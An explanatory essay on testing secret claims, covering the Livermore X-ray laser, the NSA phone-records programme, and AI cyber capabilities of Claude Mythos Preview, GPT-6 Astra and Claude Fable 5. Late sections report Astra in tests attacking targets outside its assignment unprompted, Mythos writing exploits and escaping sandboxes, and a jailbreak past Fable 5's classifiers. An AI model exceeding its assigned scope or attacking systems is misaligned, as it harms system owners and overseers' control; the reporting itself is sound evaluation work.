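Nearly everyone who reviewed the claims had ties to the laboratories. Batzel, who stopped Woodruff's letters from going out, ran an institution that wanted more money for the laser. Foster had helped form Livermore and directed it in the 1960s, and Dacey had been president of Sandia, another nuclear weapons laboratory. GAO noted in 1986 that the scientists the press had called critics were programme participants or peer reviewers. It meant this as reassurance, because they knew the work well and generally supported it, but they also had reasons to keep their criticism inside the programme.

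Secrecy made exaggerations even harder to correct. In June 1985 Andrew Sessler, who worked on a different Livermore laser, complained to Batzel that Wood had published power figures for that laser in a letter to the Wall Street Journal, although security rules barred Sessler's own team from publishing its results. *Spate of Highly Publicized Tests*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that several informed observers said Wood's figures were wrong but that classification prevented them from giving the right ones.

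Woodruff's letters might not have changed any decision. On 11 June 1985, hours before Teller was due to see Reagan, Keyworth warned the White House chief of staff about Wood's "rather startling claims" (*Memorandum From the Science Advisor to the President*, 1985). He wrote that the laser's feasibility was uncertain and that Teller would probably ask for $50–80 million for underground tests. So at least one recipient of Teller's letters had discounted them. A written correction would still have been useful, because officials can pass a letter to colleagues and compare it with later results. Dacey thought Batzel had acted within his authority but conceded that fuller documentation of Woodruff's views would have improved the record.

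The best independent check came from the American Physical Society. The government gave the society's panel access to classified material, though the Pentagon later declined the society's offer to study the Patriot. After 18 months the panel concluded that it would take at least a decade of research just to decide whether laser and particle-beam weapons were feasible, according to The Scientist's *The APS Report Weathers Its Critics*. The only technical challenge to the report came from Wood and a Los Alamos scientist, Gregory Canavan. The panel wrote that researchers still had to validate many of the physical concepts behind the X-ray laser before anyone could evaluate it for missile defence. Woodruff had tried to tell Keyworth much the same thing in December 1983, more than three years before the society published its report in April 1987.

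Woodruff and the panel could both read the secret evidence. Woodruff's director could stop him from writing to officials, but the panel did not work for Livermore. Besides a clearance, a reviewer needs to be able to report findings that the people making the claim would rather not send.

### Money, arms control and the last test

The laser received money for reasons besides Teller's letters. Physics Today reported in December 1983, the month of his first letter, that an official study had already urged rapid work on a system to track targets and point the laser at them. For fiscal year 1986, the SDI office gave Livermore $20 million for the programme, and the Defense Department proposed to transfer another $62 million to the weapons laboratories, most of it for Livermore's X-ray laser research. The press reported that Teller had told SDI officials in September 1985 that Reagan backed an extra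 $100 million.

By then the Department of Energy was giving a different reason for speeding up the work. It argued that a Soviet X-ray laser could destroy American defences in space, and that the United States could assess this danger only by doing the research itself. On this reasoning, doubts about whether the laser would work justified spending more on it. Keyworth, too, wanted to keep the programme as a "hedge" against a Soviet breakthrough, although he thought the weapon destabilising because it would be well suited to a surprise attack.

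Nitze, who received the claim about the desk-sized weapon, was preparing for arms talks with the Soviet Union. Teller argued against agreements that would restrict underground nuclear tests, because Livermore could not develop the laser without such tests. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Reagan refused to limit SDI research to the laboratory for ten years, and the two sides left without an agreement. Historians disagree about whether the X-ray laser influenced him. Livermore officials had told GAO that they planned no tests in space, and Hecht writes that Reagan resisted putting a new generation of nuclear weapons there.

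The government sharply cut spending on the laser as a weapon from 1988, but underground tests continued. In July 1992 the Department of Energy cancelled the last scheduled test under a new policy that limited nuclear tests to improving the safety and reliability of weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Star Wars’ Test Is Quietly Canceled* (1992). Hecht thinks Livermore can reasonably claim to have made the first X-ray laser, but he doubts the government will ever publish the results.

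## The NSA phone-records programme and the test of necessity

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, collected American call records in bulk from late 2001 to 2015. The programme plainly worked, in that analysts could search the records almost instantly, whereas nobody outside the weapons laboratories could tell whether the X-ray laser would ever work. People disagreed about whether the country needed the programme, but they could argue about that in public only after June 2013, when the Guardian published documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked. A small oversight agency then read the secret files and applied a counterfactual test, comparing what the programme had achieved with what investigators could have done without it.

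### From one number to 420,000

President George W. Bush authorised the collection of phone records in October 2001, after the 11 September attacks. From May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears government surveillance requests in secret, approved it under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. That section let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. The court's orders, which it renewed about every 90 days, required certain telephone companies to send the NSA their new call records daily. A record gave the two numbers and the date, time and length of the call, but not the conversation, the callers' names or the location of a mobile phone. The NSA could keep each record for five years.

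To search the records, an analyst needed a starting number, called a seed. One of 22 designated officials first had to find a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the seed was associated with a terrorist group named in the court's orders. The suspicion might rest on, for example, one intelligence report describing a man's emails to a known terrorist about an attack and another giving his phone number. The software then listed every number in contact with the seed (the first hop), every number in contact with the first-hop numbers (the second hop), and every number in contact with the second-hop numbers (the third hop).

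The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) illustrates how quickly the set of numbers grows with each hop. If each number has 75 new contacts, one seed leads to 75 numbers at the first hop, 5,625 at the second and about 422,000 at the third. In 2012 the court also let the NSA run these searches automatically and keep the results in a separate store, which analysts could search without needing any suspicion about the number they entered. The agency used about 300 seeds that year, so the board estimated that the store would cover more than 120 million numbers, assuming the seeds had no contacts in common.

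The FBI had other ways to get a suspect's call records, such as a subpoena or a national security letter (a written demand that needs no judge's approval). But these could take days or longer, companies had to keep records for only 18 months, and the records obtained usually covered only the suspect's direct contacts. With the bulk database, an analyst could learn at once that two suspects had both called the same third person, even if that person had not seemed worth investigating.

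### What the 54 cases were

On 12 June 2013 the NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, told a Senate committee that surveillance had disrupted, or helped to disrupt, "dozens of terrorist events", according to *NSA Chief Urges Public Debate of Terrorist Surveillance*, a report from DVIDS, the US military's news service. Within days President Obama said the information had averted at least 50 threats. On 21 June the NSA gave several congressional committees a list of 54 cases. Alexander usually described these cases with some care, saying that the programmes had "contributed to our understanding" and in many cases helped to disrupt plots.

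Others dropped the qualification. In July Representative Mike Rogers, chair of the House Intelligence Committee, told the House that the programmes had "stopped and thwarted terrorist attacks" 54 times in the United States and Europe. ProPublica's *Claim on “Attacks Thwarted” by NSA Spreads Despite Lack of Evidence* (2013) traced the claim through officials, politicians and news reports, and found no evidence for it. In a clip that WNYC Studios broadcast, Representative James Lankford went further than Rogers and placed all 54 plots in the United States.

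Alexander's own breakdown, in a speech that the NSA published, contradicts both congressmen. Only 42 of the 54 cases involved disrupted plots, while the other 12 involved material support for terrorism, such as sending money. Only 13 of the 54 had a link to the United States. The list also combined two surveillance programmes. Under Section 702 of a different law, the NSA collected the content of foreigners' emails and calls abroad, and most of the cases relied on that programme. The phone records had contributed to 12 of the 54. Anyone who credited the phone programme with all 54 was therefore counting four and a half times as many cases as its records had contributed to, and how much they contributed to those 12 is a separate question.

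### How the board examined the agencies' best cases

Congress had made the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board an independent agency in 2007, to weigh counterterrorism measures against privacy and civil liberties. The president appoints its five members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party. A week after the first news story, thirteen senators asked the board to investigate.

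The board's members received classified briefings from the NSA, the FBI, the CIA and others, watched a demonstration of the phone-records system, and read secret court opinions and inspectors' reports. They sent the agencies questions about anything unclear in the files and got answers. The agencies also checked the board's factual account of the programme's effectiveness, but nobody outside the board reviewed the substance of its analysis. Officials reviewed the report for classified information, and the board wrote that none of the resulting changes affected its analysis. Unlike Roy Woodruff at Livermore, the members had no director who could stop them from reporting their findings.

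A majority of three of the five members accepted that intelligence work is cumulative and that a tool can be valuable without ever supplying the decisive clue. But they thought a programme affecting nearly every American needed more than some value to justify it. They therefore asked whether investigators could have obtained comparable results by less intrusive means, and whether any remaining benefit outweighed the harm to privacy.

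They then took the 12 cases in which the intelligence agencies themselves said that phone records had "contributed to a success story". This selection favoured the programme, which makes a poor result more telling. The agencies could not easily say that their best example was too secret to show, either, because the members were cleared reviewers. The board sorted the cases by the kind of help the records had given:

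| Kind of help | Cases |
|---|---|
| Showing that a foreign suspect or plot had no US link | 5 |
| Adding or confirming details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Helping to rank urgent leads quickly | 4 |
| Identifying an unknown terrorism suspect | 1 |
| Discovering that a known suspect had entered the United States | 0 |
| Discovering a plot | 0 |
| Disrupting a plot | 0 |

The counts add up to more than 12 because some cases belong in several categories. Finally, the board asked of each case what the FBI had already known, how it had found out, and whether a targeted request could have produced the rest.

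Officials often cited the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The NSA had been monitoring an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when it intercepted emails to him from someone in the United States who wanted help mixing explosives. The FBI used a national security letter to identify the sender as Najibullah Zazi, followed him from Colorado to New York, and found bomb components in apartments there. The phone records did not lead investigators to the apartments or to Zazi's associates in the city. The records produced one concrete result, a previously unknown phone number for Adis Medunjanin, a conspirator whom the FBI had already identified by other means. The FBI did not arrest Medunjanin until January 2010, four months after the plot collapsed, so the database's speed apparently made no difference.

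Two other public cases were even weaker. In an investigation of an early plan to attack the New York Stock Exchange, the NSA searched the phone records only after the FBI had found the plot and identified the people involved. In the case of David Coleman Headley, who helped to plan the 2008 attacks in Mumbai, the records repeated what the FBI had learned from other sources about his calls. The board said it knew of no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had "made a concrete difference in the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation".

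### The Moalin case

The one suspect the programme arguably helped to identify was Basaaly Moalin, who lived in San Diego. In 2007 the NSA was tracking a phone number in Somalia that it associated with the militant group al-Shabaab. It found an indirect connection to a San Diego number and told the FBI, which traced the number to Moalin. The FBI had investigated him some years before and closed the case for lack of information. It now reopened the case, and in 2013 a jury convicted Moalin and three other men of sending money to al-Shabaab. None of them faced charges over a planned attack.

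The board agreed that the NSA's tip had started the investigation, but doubted that the agency had needed a national database to produce it. Moalin's number was already linked to other open FBI investigations, so agents might have noticed it anyway. The NSA also had a particular Somali number to start from, and could have sought only the American call records connected with it.

This is the weakest of the board's comparisons, because a targeted request usually reveals only direct contacts and the connection to Moalin was indirect. The board noted that at least one company had been able to supply contacts of contacts on request, but it conceded that conventional methods might have been slower or less likely to find him. On a fair reading, the programme may have made a difference once in seven years, in a case about money. In 2020 a federal appeals court upheld the convictions but ruled that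 the bulk collection had violated the surveillance statute. The judges, who had read the classified record, added that officials' public statements had given an impression of the programme's role in the case that did not match that record.

### Peace of mind and fire insurance

The two Republican members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, disagreed with the majority about the programme's value, though they had seen the same evidence. Both voted for immediate limits on the programme, including an end to the third hop, but opposed shutting it down.

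Cook thought the majority had treated stopping an attack as the most important measure of success, and possibly the only one. She thought a tool was also valuable if it helped investigators rank leads, confirm what other sources told them, or satisfy themselves that a foreign plot had no American branch. Five of the 12 cases were of this last kind. Ruling out a US link lets agents spend their time on plots that have one. The majority accepted this, but questioned whether it could justify collecting everyone's records. In these five cases it relied more on that doubt than on showing how else the agents could have got the answer. Without the database, an analyst would have had to ask each phone company about the foreign number and combine the replies, which is possible but takes time.

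Cook also applied the majority's reasoning to privacy, asking how much the programme really reduced it if the government could do nearly everything the programme did with its other powers. She was right to ask, because a counterfactual test should cover harms as well as benefits. But unlike the bulk programme, a subpoena for a suspect's records leaves most people's call records out of government hands. Her own answer to the question was that collecting records matters much less than looking at them, and that analysts had seen the information of fewer than one person in a million.

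Brand made the best case for keeping the programme. Some officials had compared it to a burglar alarm or a fire insurance policy, which is worth having even if there has been no burglary or fire. She argued similarly that its main benefit was making the data immediately available, and that this benefit might become clear only when the country faced another large plot. The reasoning is sound but limited. A tool that stops one attack every 20 years on average has about a 70% chance of stopping none in any seven-year period, so the lack of a success doesn't prove that it is useless.

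The majority replied that the programme had already had chances to warn of attacks. It gave no advance warning of the subway plot, the attempt to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day 2009, or the failed car bomb in Times Square. The comparison itself also has a problem, because a householder should not buy an expensive policy when a much cheaper one gives nearly the same cover. Defenders of the programme therefore had to describe a plot that bulk records would reveal in time and targeted requests would not.

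The programme's defenders cited the 11 September attacks as a case in which it would have helped. In early 2000 the NSA listened to calls between an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen and a man called Khalid, but didn't know that he was calling from San Diego. He was Khalid al-Mihdhar, later one of the hijackers. Robert Mueller, who directed the FBI in 2001, testified that the phone records would have given investigators an opportunity to prevent the attacks. Rachel Brand, a member of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, found this persuasive. But the NSA already knew the safe house's number, and the board pointed out that the government could have asked American phone companies for any calls to or from it. The CIA also knew that al-Mihdhar had a US visa, but failed to tell the FBI or put him on a watchlist.

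Even the dissenters did not claim that the government had proved its case. Cook agreed that the government had failed to show that the programme, as then designed, justified its risks to privacy. She wanted the agencies to develop ways to measure how much each programme adds to the others, and Brand wanted formal reviews at regular intervals. The government had run the programme for 12 years without a public test of this kind.

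### The courts, Congress and the successor programme

Two federal judges had reached opposite conclusions about the programme. On 16 December 2013 Judge Richard Leon held in Washington that it was probably unconstitutional. He cited ProPublica's article and observed that the government had not named one case in which the bulk records had stopped an imminent attack. On 27 December Judge William Pauley upheld the programme in New York. He thought its effectiveness could not seriously be disputed, and gave the subway, stock exchange and Headley cases as examples, relying on the government's account of them. The board compared that account with the files and reported four weeks after his ruling that the records had offered little or nothing of unique value in any of the three cases.

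The collection continued after the report. A year later, the board reviewed its recommendations and marked the first, to end the programme, as "Not implemented (implementing legislation proposed)", Common Dreams (2015) reported. In May 2015 a federal appeals court rejected Pauley's reading of Section 215, and in June Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which banned bulk collection under that section. The phone companies now kept the records, and the NSA needed a court order for a specific number or similar search term to get records up to two hops from it. Bulk collection stopped that November, 22 months after the board recommended ending it.

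In 2020 the board reported that the NSA had spent about $100 million on the successor programme between 2015 and 2019 and had produced 15 intelligence reports from it. Only two gave the FBI information it did not already have. After one, the FBI looked into a person and took no further action, and after the other it opened an investigation. The companies had also sent the NSA records that it had no authority to hold, and in 2018 the agency deleted everything it had collected under the new law. It closed the programme in early 2019, and the legal authority lapsed in March 2020. The successor programme kept access to the second hop, which had been a main argument for bulk collection, so its low yield suggests that investigators rarely needed that access.

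### The board since 2025

On 21 January 2025, the day after President Trump's second inauguration, his staff emailed board members Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, asking them to resign. When they refused, he fired them without giving a reason. MeriTalk reported that he also dismissed Sharon Bradford Franklin, whose term had only days left. The firings left the board with one Republican member and no quorum, according to *Travis LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties* (2025), Midpage's summary of LeBlanc and Felten's lawsuit.

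In May 2025 a district judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful and ordered the government to reinstate both men. The D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended the order that summer. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* that lawyers for the two were still arguing the appeal in November 2026. A victory would not give the board the three members it needs for a quorum. The district judge's order had allowed Felten to serve only until January 2026, so at most LeBlanc could return.

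The board's staff can still examine secret programmes. In spring 2026 they published a report on Section 702, shortly before Congress was due to vote on renewing it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a legal blog post that favoured renewal, relays the staff's finding that nearly two thirds of the president's daily intelligence briefs in 2025 contained information from that surveillance. Like the claim about 54 cases, this figure counts how often officials used the material and doesn't show what they would have known without it. The staff also learned of threats to life and infrastructure that searches for information about Americans had helped to stop, which is closer to the evidence a necessity claim needs. But in 2014 five members from two parties examined the agencies' cases, and readers could compare the majority's reasoning with the dissents. The board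 now has one member, so it can't offer readers that comparison.

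## Claude Mythos Preview, a model its developer called too dangerous for general release

Security clearances let the oversight board's members read the NSA's files, but they don't give anyone access to an AI company's private records. People who doubt a company's claims about its model usually have to rely on what the company publishes and on the testers it allows.

### The precedent of GPT-2

In February 2019 the American company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write paragraphs of believable text. The company withheld the full model and released a much smaller one, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that OpenAI was hinting at dangers without backing them up.

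OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the largest in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that OpenAI wanted time between releases to study the risks and benefits. Meanwhile, several outside researchers replicated GPT-2 in whole or in part, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, so the restriction was already becoming less effective.

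In November OpenAI reported that people gave text from the largest model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the August version. It treated this small gap as a reason to release the model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That evidence came mainly from the smaller versions, because OpenAI had not yet released the largest. OpenAI therefore could not tell from it whether the original warning had been wrong or the delay had prevented misuse.

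### What Anthropic claimed and what it withheld

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave about 50 partners access through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in important software before other people had models as capable.

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software do what it should not, and an exploit is a working attack that uses the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers do not yet know about, so no repair (or "patch") exists. Anthropic claimed that Mythos had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

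The main technical evidence is in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, by Anthropic's own staff (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). They put the model on an isolated machine with a program's source code, asked it to find a vulnerability and left it to work. Different copies of the model concentrated on different files, and a final copy checked whether the reported flaws were real and important. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings.

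The most serious of these was 27 years old. Computers number the data they send each other, and the receiver reports which ranges of numbers have arrived. OpenBSD checked the end of each reported range but not the start. An attacker could send a starting number about two billion away from the real ones, which made the arithmetic overflow. OpenBSD's checks then treated the number as both below one limit and above another, and the system crashed when it tried to write to a memory location that did not exist.

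Mythos found code in FreeBSD, a related system, that copied up to 400 bytes of a stranger's message into a space with room for 96. It then wrote an exploit that let a stranger take complete control of the server. According to Carlini and colleagues, nobody helped Mythos after the first request.

Carlini and colleagues also compared Mythos with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, on flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, had already patched. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos produced 181. However, the test version of Firefox lacked the sandbox, a barrier that normally stops a hijacked web page from reaching the rest of the computer, so the 181 exploits would not have been enough to take over an ordinary user's machine. They wrote that Mythos had also escaped browser sandboxes in other tests, but they gave no details of those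 flaws, which were unpatched.

They also reported that after several thousand scans of Linux, Mythos had failed to exploit any Linux flaw remotely, though it could take full control of a Linux machine where it already had an ordinary user account.

Over 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details. Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some claims hard to verify. They published hash commitments, a kind of digital fingerprint, for a small number of the withheld documents so that Anthropic could later prove it had them in April.

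### The simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests AI models and publishes some of its results, got access to Mythos and ran its own tests. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the institute reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises that required breaking into a system and retrieving a hidden piece of text. No model could complete any of these exercises before April 2025.

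A real attack requires many such steps in a row, so AISI had also built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. AISI estimated that this would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which imitates a network that controls industrial equipment.

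*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos, which AISI tested in May, finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, two equally good versions would still differ by 3 or more successes on The Last Ones about a quarter of the time. The first success on Cooling Tower makes real improvement more likely.

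The simulated networks were easier to attack than many real ones because they had no human defenders or defensive software, and actions that would have set off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

These tests also didn't measure Anthropic's most striking claim, that the model can find flaws experts have missed for decades in widely used software. Taking over a practice network shows only that a model can plan and carry out a long attack. The people who maintain the software are best placed to judge the claim about flaws.

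### What the maintainers found

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not say how much computing time went into each search, so some of the difference may come from more computing time rather than a better model. Mozilla's decision to fix the flaws is still evidence that they were real.

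The FreeBSD project confirmed the flaw Anthropic showcased in an advisory on 26 March. AISLE, a security company whose AI system competes with Anthropic's, lists the advisory among those credited to Nicholas Carlini. The advisory is good evidence that the flaw was real, but it doesn't show how much help the model had, and for that we have only Anthropic's account.

Mythos's results were less impressive on curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), by project lead Daniel Stenberg, reports that only one of the five vulnerabilities Mythos flagged was real. Three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug with no security consequences. People had already searched curl thoroughly, including with other AI tools, so few easy flaws may have been left. But SecurityWeek reported that a later release fixed 18 more vulnerabilities, one of them 25 years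 old, which a community effort had discovered after the Mythos scan.

In November 2026 an Anthropic scanning service sent curl 45 more claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as "just bugs". He thought the reports were high quality but labelled far too many bugs as vulnerabilities. The result is only weak evidence against Mythos, because Anthropic does not appear to say which model the service uses and curl had recently raised its threshold for what counts as a vulnerability.

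By late May, Mythos had reported 6,202 vulnerabilities that were high or critical by its own rating, across more than 1,000 open-source projects. Outside security firms working with Anthropic, and occasionally Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of them. They judged 90.6% to be real, but only 62.4% to be as serious as the model had estimated. The 90.6% figure is generous because Anthropic counts a finding as real even if someone else has already reported it or the maintainers decide not to fix it.

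Maintainers generally rated the flaws as less severe than Claude did. Almost five months after the launch, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of findings in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Among the flaws that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 findings as patched, while its ledger listed 202.

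Garrity pointed out that 202 is only 0.8% of the 26,153 findings Anthropic claimed. This is a poor measure of accuracy, since nobody had yet checked most of them and only about a tenth had reached the ledger. It is more awkward for Anthropic that it had withdrawn 245 of the findings in the ledger, more than had been fixed. Another 2,096 were with maintainers awaiting a confirmed fix, so that balance could still change a good deal. The claim of "thousands of vulnerabilities" was probably right, but fewer were serious than the model's own ratings implied.

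### Could cheaper models have done it?

Keeping Mythos back would protect hardly anyone if people could find the same flaws with a model that was already public. Stanislav Fort of AISLE tested this with eight small, cheap models. He reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight spotted the FreeBSD flaw when he gave them the faulty function and explained what it did. Only one worked out the full OpenBSD flaw, although he had prompted them to think about what happens when the numbers wrap around.

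Choosing the right function is much of the work, since an operating system contains a great many. Fort acknowledged that he had not tested whether the models could find the flaw on their own or write a working exploit. After a reader's challenge, he also showed six of the models the repaired FreeBSD code. Three reported a vulnerability in it every time, and only one never did. If a model reports vulnerabilities just as often in repaired code as in faulty code, its reports can't help a user tell the two apart.

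AISLE answered part of the criticism with a scanning tool that examines a whole codebase. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that small models using the tool repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw without being pointed to the vulnerable function. Semgrep, another code-scanning company, gave several models, including Opus 4.6, the right files and simply asked them to find vulnerabilities, but none correctly identified either flaw. Both companies sell tools that help models search code, so both had an interest in showing that the tools matter. Their results are compatible if a good tool can make up for much of a weaker model's disadvantage on simple flaws.

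The gap looks wider for exploits. ExploitBench, an academic test built with Anthropic's support, measures how far models can turn known flaws in a browser component into attacks. Mythos took full control with 16 to 18 of 41 flaws, while GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model already on public sale, did so with one or two. Fort himself thought Mythos stood apart in the most inventive parts of exploit writing. The objection that cheaper models can do the same is therefore fair for some of Anthropic's examples of finding flaws, but weak against its claims about exploiting them.

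### Danger as advertising

The security expert Bruce Schneier called Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), a post on his blog Schneier on Security. He complained that journalists had repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He also objected that Anthropic asked for trust while refusing to release details.

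A company has a commercial incentive to call its model too dangerous to sell, because doing so also tells investors and future customers how powerful the model is. Restricting access then limits the number of people who could show that the model is less powerful than claimed. The company might therefore give the same warning about a much less capable model.

But Anthropic gave up sales by holding the model back. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security, though organisations that use the credits may later become paying customers. Warnings can also lead to government restrictions, and in June 2026 a US export order took a later Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, offline. These drawbacks make a pure publicity stunt less likely, but they don't show whether the claims were accurate. A company can also believe its own warning and profit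 from it.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, made a different objection, that Mythos only continued an existing trend. AISI's measurements are some evidence against this. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos and GPT-5.5 both "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend, but adds that this might be a one-time jump.

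Even if Marcus is wrong about the trend, Anthropic's restriction could only give defenders a little extra time if a second company had a model anywhere near as good within weeks. Anthropic made a similar point in May, when it predicted that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos.

### OpenAI's Critical label for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI made a comparable claim five months after Anthropic. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, it said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" risk level for cyber capabilities under its own safety rules. Unlike Anthropic, which had kept its whole model from the public, OpenAI began rolling out Astra on 3 September in a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, and limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

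Before Astra's release, AISI tested it without OpenAI's safety classifiers, which are separate automated systems that detect and block harmful requests or answers. The Next Web (September 2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* that in some runs, Astra carried out a simulated supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other systems rely on) against targets outside its assignment, without being asked to. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did this less often.

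This is outside evidence that Astra can carry out a sophisticated attack and sometimes does so without instructions. It does not confirm the Critical label, because the attacks took place in a simulation. The test also ran without classifiers, so it does not show how much help a malicious customer could get from the version on sale. To find that out, testers would have to try to defeat that version's protections.

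### How much of the danger outsiders confirmed

Outsiders confirmed a good part of Anthropic's capability claim. Maintainers accepted and fixed real flaws, some very old, and AISI watched Mythos take over a simulated company network from start to finish. In April, the claims about unpatched flaws in browsers and operating systems rested mostly on Anthropic's word, and its hash commitments could not show whether the hidden exploits worked.

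The danger claim also requires that attackers would do serious damage with the model before defenders could respond. There is some evidence that defenders would be slow. By 22 May maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked it to slow down because they could not keep up. Many of those reports were recent, so the figure exaggerates the delay, but there were too few people to write patches.

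Flaws also stay dangerous after a patch exists, because many users are slow to install it. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos a list of 100 known Linux flaws. It chose 40 as potentially exploitable and wrote working exploits in more than half of its attempts. One of the more difficult exploits took under a day and cost less than $2,000. If outsiders could reproduce this result, it would be better evidence of danger than the number of zero-days, since an attacker could use the method on any organisation that is late with its updates.

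No outside test measured how many attackers would use Mythos, or how much more harm they would do with it than with GPT-5.5 and other public tools. Garrity's review reports that maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws in the ledger before Anthropic reported them, so other people were finding some of the same weaknesses. Attackers could presumably find them too, which supports Anthropic's call for faster patching but also means that withholding Mythos kept fewer flaws from attackers than the raw totals suggest. The evidence justified a short delay while defenders caught up, but it did not establish that general release would have caused a disaster.

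## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

On 9 June 2026, two months after calling Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with similar capabilities, to the public. It released Claude Mythos 5 the same day to Project Glasswing partners only. The two share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had extra safeguards to stop people using it for hacking. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to withhold both from foreigners, after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. Both sides thought the underlying model was dangerous in the wrong hands, but they disagreed about how much of its dangerous capability the jailbreak had made accessible.

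### From release to recall

Fable 5's main safeguard was a set of classifiers that flagged potentially harmful requests, which the system then passed to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company, the US government, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to defeat these safeguards before release. None found a "universal jailbreak", which would unlock a wide range of hacking help, though Anthropic had warned that narrower jailbreaks probably existed. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, but no official has confirmed this publicly.

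On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned his researchers' discovery to White House officials during a call about something else. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little financial reason to exaggerate. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

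Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models and did not explain the threat. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it had shut off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

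On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

### What Lutnick's letter contained

Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country counts as a "deemed export", so the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. It threatened criminal and civil penalties and had no end date.

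Reuters and Bloomberg both saw the letter. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes Lutnick's stated fear that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in the same newspaper, says he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. The accounts are compatible, because a letter can name a danger without giving evidence of it. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. Lutnick had therefore claimed there was a danger without specifying a capability that anyone could test.

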